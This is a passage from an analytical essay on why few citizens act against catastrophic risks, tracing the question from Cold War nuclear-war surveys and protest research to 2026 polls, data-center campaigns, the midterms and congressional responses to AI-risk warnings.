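Millions of people expected a catastrophe and felt powerless during the Cold War. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two (Tyler and McGraw, 1983). About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, and 77% wanted both superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals.

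These people had a large stake by their own estimates. Suppose someone thought she had a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear war and that a freeze would remove a tenth of the danger. If her life is valued at $13 million, her B would be about $430,000, more than three times the $130,000 in the running example. Yet Fiske sums up how people responded as "Most people do nothing." They didn't write to their representatives, join or fund antinuclear groups, or even sign petitions.

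Tyler and McGraw's results help to explain why. As Fiske reports them, they distinguish antinuclear activists from survivalists, who prepared to live through a war:

| | Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | Can people survive it? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizen | No | No | Nothing |
| Antinuclear activist | Yes | No | Wrote to Congress, gave money |
| Survivalist | No | Yes | Built shelters, stored food and water |

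Activists and survivalists both did what they thought would work. Survivalism is also what we would expect from the apathy argument, because a shelter protects the household that builds it whether or not strangers do their part. Survivalists had little sense of control over their lives in general, which is harder to explain. Their confidence seems to have been limited to shelters and supplies.

People who thought nuclear war was both likely and very destructive were also more willing to get involved, and activists typically thought about it for several minutes a day. Fiske therefore explains activism by perceived efficacy and by salience, meaning how often an issue is on someone's mind.

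*The Day After*, a television film showing the aftermath of a nuclear attack, provided a rough test of what happens when a danger becomes more vivid but people's sense of influence stays the same. For a few weeks after its broadcast in November 1983, people thought about nuclear war more often, whether or not they had watched the film. They also became more pessimistic about surviving one. But studies repeatedly found no effect on their opinions about nuclear policy, and they felt no more able to influence it. Congress and the White House received no flood of letters or calls. Some people did contact antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information. The film couldn't have raised support for a nuclear freeze much, since most people already favored one, but it could have led more of them to act on that view.

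Frightening people can also backfire. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* describes an experiment in which fear increased activism among women and reduced it among men. People's intentions to act depended directly on denial and on how much power they felt they had over political events.

Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, also attribute inaction to people's sense that their own efforts don't matter. They add that people who think acting would make no difference may fail to recognize real threats. If so, a low p can make people underestimate B, and some people who seem unconcerned may have stopped paying attention because they felt helpless. Fuld and Nevin concluded that teaching people about the danger would achieve little unless it also convinced them that they could do something about it.

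Fiske didn't think the inactive majority was irrational. She argued that if people are right that their activism would have no effect, they can reasonably do nothing about a war they expect to die in. She also stressed that nobody knows whether citizens can help prevent a nuclear war. Her 1987 article *People's reactions to nuclear war* discusses the same questions, and in it she warns psychologists against insisting that people should treat this issue differently from other political ones.

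### The collective interest model

These studies do not establish whether feeling influential leads people to become active. Activism could instead make people feel influential, since those who spend their weekends at rallies have a motive to believe that rallies work.

Research on protest in West Germany dealt with this problem more directly. It used what political scientists call the collective interest model. According to Finkel and Muller (1998), in *Rational choice and the dynamics of collective political action*, the model predicts that people will protest to the extent that they:

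1. are unhappy with what the government provides;
2. believe that a group effort can succeed;
3. believe that their own participation makes success more likely.

In the terms used so far, a person compares the cost of protesting with:

perceived chance of success × perceived importance of her own part × value of success to her

Suppose a woman thinks that a campaign for AI oversight has a 30% chance of success and that a thousandth of this chance depends on her. She therefore estimates her p at 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. With $130,000 at stake, taking part seems worth $39 to her. That justifies a $15 letter but not a four-hour protest that takes $120 worth of her time. If the campaign has 100,000 equally important members, she has overestimated her influence a hundredfold, and taking part is worth only 39 cents.

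People can come to believe that their participation matters because they feel politically capable in general, or because they accept a principle such as "united we stand, divided we fall", which implies that the group needs every member. *Personal Influence, Collective Rationality, and Mass Political Action* (Finkel, Muller and Opp, 1989) tested both explanations on a national sample of West Germans and on two communities where protest was common. A sense of personal influence helped explain both legal and illegal protest, while belief in unity helped explain only legal protest.

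Finkel and Muller then used a panel survey to measure people's attitudes in a first interview and ask the same people in a later one what protests they had joined since. Because the attitudes were measured first, these protests couldn't have caused them. The three conditions in the model still predicted who would protest, while private rewards such as money, social approval or the enjoyment of taking part had little effect. This counts against Olson's view that large groups need such rewards to get their members to act. But protesting also changed some of the attitudes in the model, partly because protest groups work to persuade members that the cause is urgent and that every one of them is needed.

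The model explains protest by what people believe about their influence, and those beliefs may be false. Lohmann discusses a book on the East German revolution that relies on such a "perception bias". The book accepts that one person in a large crowd may have no real influence, but argues that people don't base their decision on this. In a published exchange (Kolsko, Muller and Opp 1987), George Kolsko objected that an early version of the model wasn't a rational-choice explanation. If protesters overestimate their influence, the model correctly predicts that they will protest, but a selfish person who knew her true p would still stay home.

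Political scientists later applied the model to global warming. In a survey of Americans, people who saw a greater risk, had more confidence in their own influence or held stronger environmental values were more likely to support climate policies, take part in environmental politics and change their own habits. Unhappiness with the government had mattered for protest, but for environmental problems, perceived risk was a better measure of what people hoped to gain. The risk and the belief that they can make a difference both seem to motivate people. A single survey can't show whether these beliefs came before the actions, however. Someone who already cycles to work for the sake of the climate may find it easier to believe that this helps.

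### How many Americans worry about AI

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed on October 5, 2026, 62% of registered US voters said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, about the same share as in August 2025. Between those dates, there were reports of AI agents breaking into corporate networks, and Jacob Coxon and other Anthropic insiders issued their warnings. Either these events persuaded few doubters, or other people became less worried at the same time.

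Other polls ask about related but different things:

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
| AP-NORC, US adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| AP-NORC, US adults | It is extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control | About 80% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | There is a high risk of extinction | 33% |

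The 62% and the 33% are consistent, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% can agree that AI "could" endanger humankind but probably wouldn't call the risk high. The 64% may include people who worry about their jobs and have never thought about extinction. People can also call human control very important without having to give up anything else for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that most people in the AP-NORC poll also called economic growth highly important.

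The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risks, surveyed about 10,000 people in the US and four European countries. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*).

Campaigners have also credited the Seismic Foundation with finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, cite its report and other polling as evidence that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60%, though they acknowledge that some polls suggest a decline in concern about AI harms. The foundation did its fieldwork in June 2025, so a two-year trend would need an earlier poll for comparison, and a difference in wording between the two could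 account for a large drop. The two Reuters/Ipsos results come from the same pollster and show no decline, so they are better evidence about the trend, at least in the US.

Telling a pollster you are worried is easy and commits you to nothing. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the killer robots in the film *Terminator*, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He seems to be in the same position as most of Fiske's respondents. About 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Someone who thinks neither party would do better than the other on AI has no reason to expect her vote to improve oversight, even if it decides the election.

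### Why warnings of extinction mobilize few people

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand rules for AI, but they think warnings of extinction are a poor way to achieve this. They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and cling to their existing beliefs as a defense against them. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And they respond less to dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

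Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

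This is evidence about which messages people prefer, not about what they do. The method only compares messages with one another, so it can't show how many people any of them would move. Even the top-ranked message might move almost nobody, and the focus groups give a reason to doubt that one in particular. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

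A randomized trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. On an index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Since the top score is exactly 100, the index probably compares the harms with each other, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but signing takes very little effort.

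Neither the stake nor efficacy explains these rankings well. A signature on a petition for AI rules presumably has about the same p whether the signer worries about her job or about extinction, so someone who calculates pB should choose the danger with the larger B. Suppose a worker thinks better rules would lower her chance of losing $50,000 in wages by five percentage points, which is worth $2,500 to her. If her life is valued at $13 million, lowering the risk of extinction by only 0.02 percentage points would be worth about as much. People who prefer the message about jobs must either think rules would lower the risk of extinction by less than that or not be making this calculation. Both are plausible. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that the public considers catastrophe from AI unlikely, and the "mass numbing" that Wiener described could weaken people's responses even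 if they thought it likely.

All three barriers concern whether people take in the danger, not whether acting would help. The Reuters/Ipsos result suggests that most people have taken it in, at least in the abstract. Fiske's review suggests instead combining the frightening message with something effective that an ordinary person can do. A trial could test this by showing everyone the same warning about extinction and telling only half of them how a letter had changed a legislator's vote. If that half wrote many more letters, perceived efficacy would be the better explanation.

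Trippenbach and colleagues also give *The Day After* as an example of a film that mobilized the public. They argue that it worked because viewers could draw on memories of the Second World War, and that AI takeover scenarios can't draw on such memories. The studies that Fiske reviewed support the claim that the film made nuclear war more salient to viewers, but do not support the claim that it moved them to political action. Fiske warned experts who feared nuclear war not to assume that everyone shared their sense of urgency. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly suspect that people who work on AI safety are unusual in being able to think about mass death without turning away.

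### Protests and local campaigns against data centers

PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning about extinction from AI, held its biggest protest so far in London in February 2026, with about 300 people. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a planned data center in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was dropped. By then, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were fighting data centers, more than double the number at the start of the year. Local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

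The numbers from London and Pennsylvania aren't directly comparable, because protesting takes much longer than signing a petition. If each protester gave six hours and each signature took two minutes, the protesters spent 1,800 hours in total and the signers spent 60, so the protest took 30 times as much time. Many more people signed the petition, which was about a local risk, but the protest shows that a few people will put a lot of effort into opposing extinction risk.

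The Pennsylvania campaign is close to what a theory of self-interested citizens predicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center would cost each nearby household $3,000 over the years in higher bills and noise. The town will reject it if enough people sign, and a resident thinks the number needed is about equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 2,500. Her signature then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being decisive. The table compares it with the letter to Congress from the earlier example, where success depended on 10 million people writing.

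| | Signing the local petition | Writing to Congress about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success to her | $3,000 | $130,000 |
| Chance of being decisive | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Expected gain | $1.50 | 6.5 cents |
| Cost of her time | $1 | $15 |

She has about 43 times as much at stake in AI oversight as in the data center, but a thousand times as much influence over the data center, so only the petition is worth her time. Local campaigns also have advantages not shown in the table. Residents can see the building site, they know the officials who will decide, and they soon find out whether they have won, so success can encourage people elsewhere to try. People who want to prevent extinction may never learn whether their efforts made a difference.

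Self-interest only partly explains these campaigns. Somebody in each town had to start the petition, find a lawyer or speak at the meetings, which takes far more than two minutes. An organizer's expected saving is at most $3,000, so if she values her time at $30 an hour, self-interest justifies at most 100 hours of work, even if she is certain that her work will decide whether the campaign succeeds. People who put in more time probably care about their neighbors, enjoy the work or overestimate their influence.

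### AI in the 2026 midterms

In the November 2026 elections, 41 local ballot measures concerned data centers. Opponents of data centers won 40 of them according to The Conversation (2026), or 39 according to Reason. Most of the measures proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning rules, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban in Ohio.

The Conversation article is by survey researchers who had asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about data centers in August. They found that 65% opposed having one built in their community, including 52% of Republicans. They then had respondents explain their opposition in their own words:

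| Reason | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the 13% gave a reason that concerned AI itself, and some of them dislike the industry for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. One respondent wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deploy it on a massive scale. But most of the stated objections would apply equally to a data center that didn't run AI.

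The local results fit the apathy theory well, because the costs fell on local residents and voting took little extra effort. Someone already in the voting booth might spend 15 seconds, worth about 12 cents, marking one more question. In a close local vote with 20,000 voters, a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving $3,000 is worth 15 cents, so even a selfish resident could find it worthwhile to answer. However, many of these votes were probably too one-sided for a single vote to have that much chance of deciding the result.

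The national results are harder to explain by self-interest. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. A vote for Congress has little effect on whether a data center is built nearby and almost no chance of changing federal AI policy. If voters thought only about their own gains, most would have no reason to consider the subject. The results better fit Edlin and colleagues' public-spirited voter, who chooses the candidate she thinks is better for everyone.

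But this is weak evidence against rational apathy. The theory predicts that people won't give up much to scrutinize AI developers, and these voters gave up very little. They were going to the polls anyway, and choosing a candidate partly because of data centers took no more time than choosing one for another reason. Exit polls also leave out everyone who stayed home, so they can't show whether concern about AI led anyone to vote. To find that out, researchers would have to compare turnout among similar people who cared more and less about AI.

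The question also combined AI with data centers. A voter who called "AI data centers" a major factor may have been thinking of her electricity bill, so her answer doesn't show that she wanted safety tests for AI systems. Calling something a major factor doesn't mean that it changed her vote, either. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed having a data center nearby, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

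Before the election, an NBC News poll found that only 3% of voters considered data centers the most important issue facing the country. Reason, which supports data centers, reports this figure but still calls the midterms a data center election. The two results are compatible because a voter can name only one most important issue but several major factors. Reason also notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, possibly because Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set the candidates apart.

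If that explanation is right, voters influenced policy without doing much, because politicians read the polls and changed their positions before anyone voted. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all previously Republican. Millions of people can sway a politician by holding an opinion that takes each of them little effort, even though none of them could do so alone. So far, though, they have swayed politicians mainly on where companies may build data centers. The 62% who think AI could endanger humankind haven't yet had a comparable effect on how developers test their systems.

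### The September alarm in Congress

A handful of AI researchers had a much more visible effect on Congress in September 2026. Solender reported that dozens of members responded to Jacob Coxon and his former colleagues at Anthropic with very different proposals. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that lets a person shut down an AI system. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee.

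Suppose Coxon's post raised the chance of better oversight by one percentage point (an invented figure). That 1 in 100 chance is more than twice the 1 in 217 that justifies 20 hours of work, and six million times the 1 in 600 million chance that an average presidential vote brings about better oversight. Even so, self-interest gives him a weak motive. The post would be worth one percent of the $130,000 stake to him, or $1,300. If he thought that oversight would lower his own chance of death by 20 percentage points instead of one, the post would still be worth only $26,000 to him. If the equity he gave up was worth more than that, he must have cared about other people or valued speaking out for its own sake.

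An ordinary citizen who posted the same words would have had no such effect. Coxon was harder to dismiss as seeking attention or profit because he had worked at the company he was warning about and had made a sacrifice to speak. This is hard for others to copy, because few have inside knowledge and the tenth researcher to resign will probably attract less notice than the first. Fiske saw a similar role for antinuclear activists, whose main contribution may have been to keep everyone else thinking about the subject.

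Attention from Congress doesn't guarantee oversight, however. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. A month later, Reuters reported that Congress had still not agreed on any limits for AI. President Trump had instead announced a voluntary safety agreement with six companies, with no stated consequences for ignoring it.

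Many Democrats told Solender that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won control of the House or Senate. They won in November, according to The Conversation. As of September, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to set up the select committee, and some members privately objected that it would take work away from their own committees.
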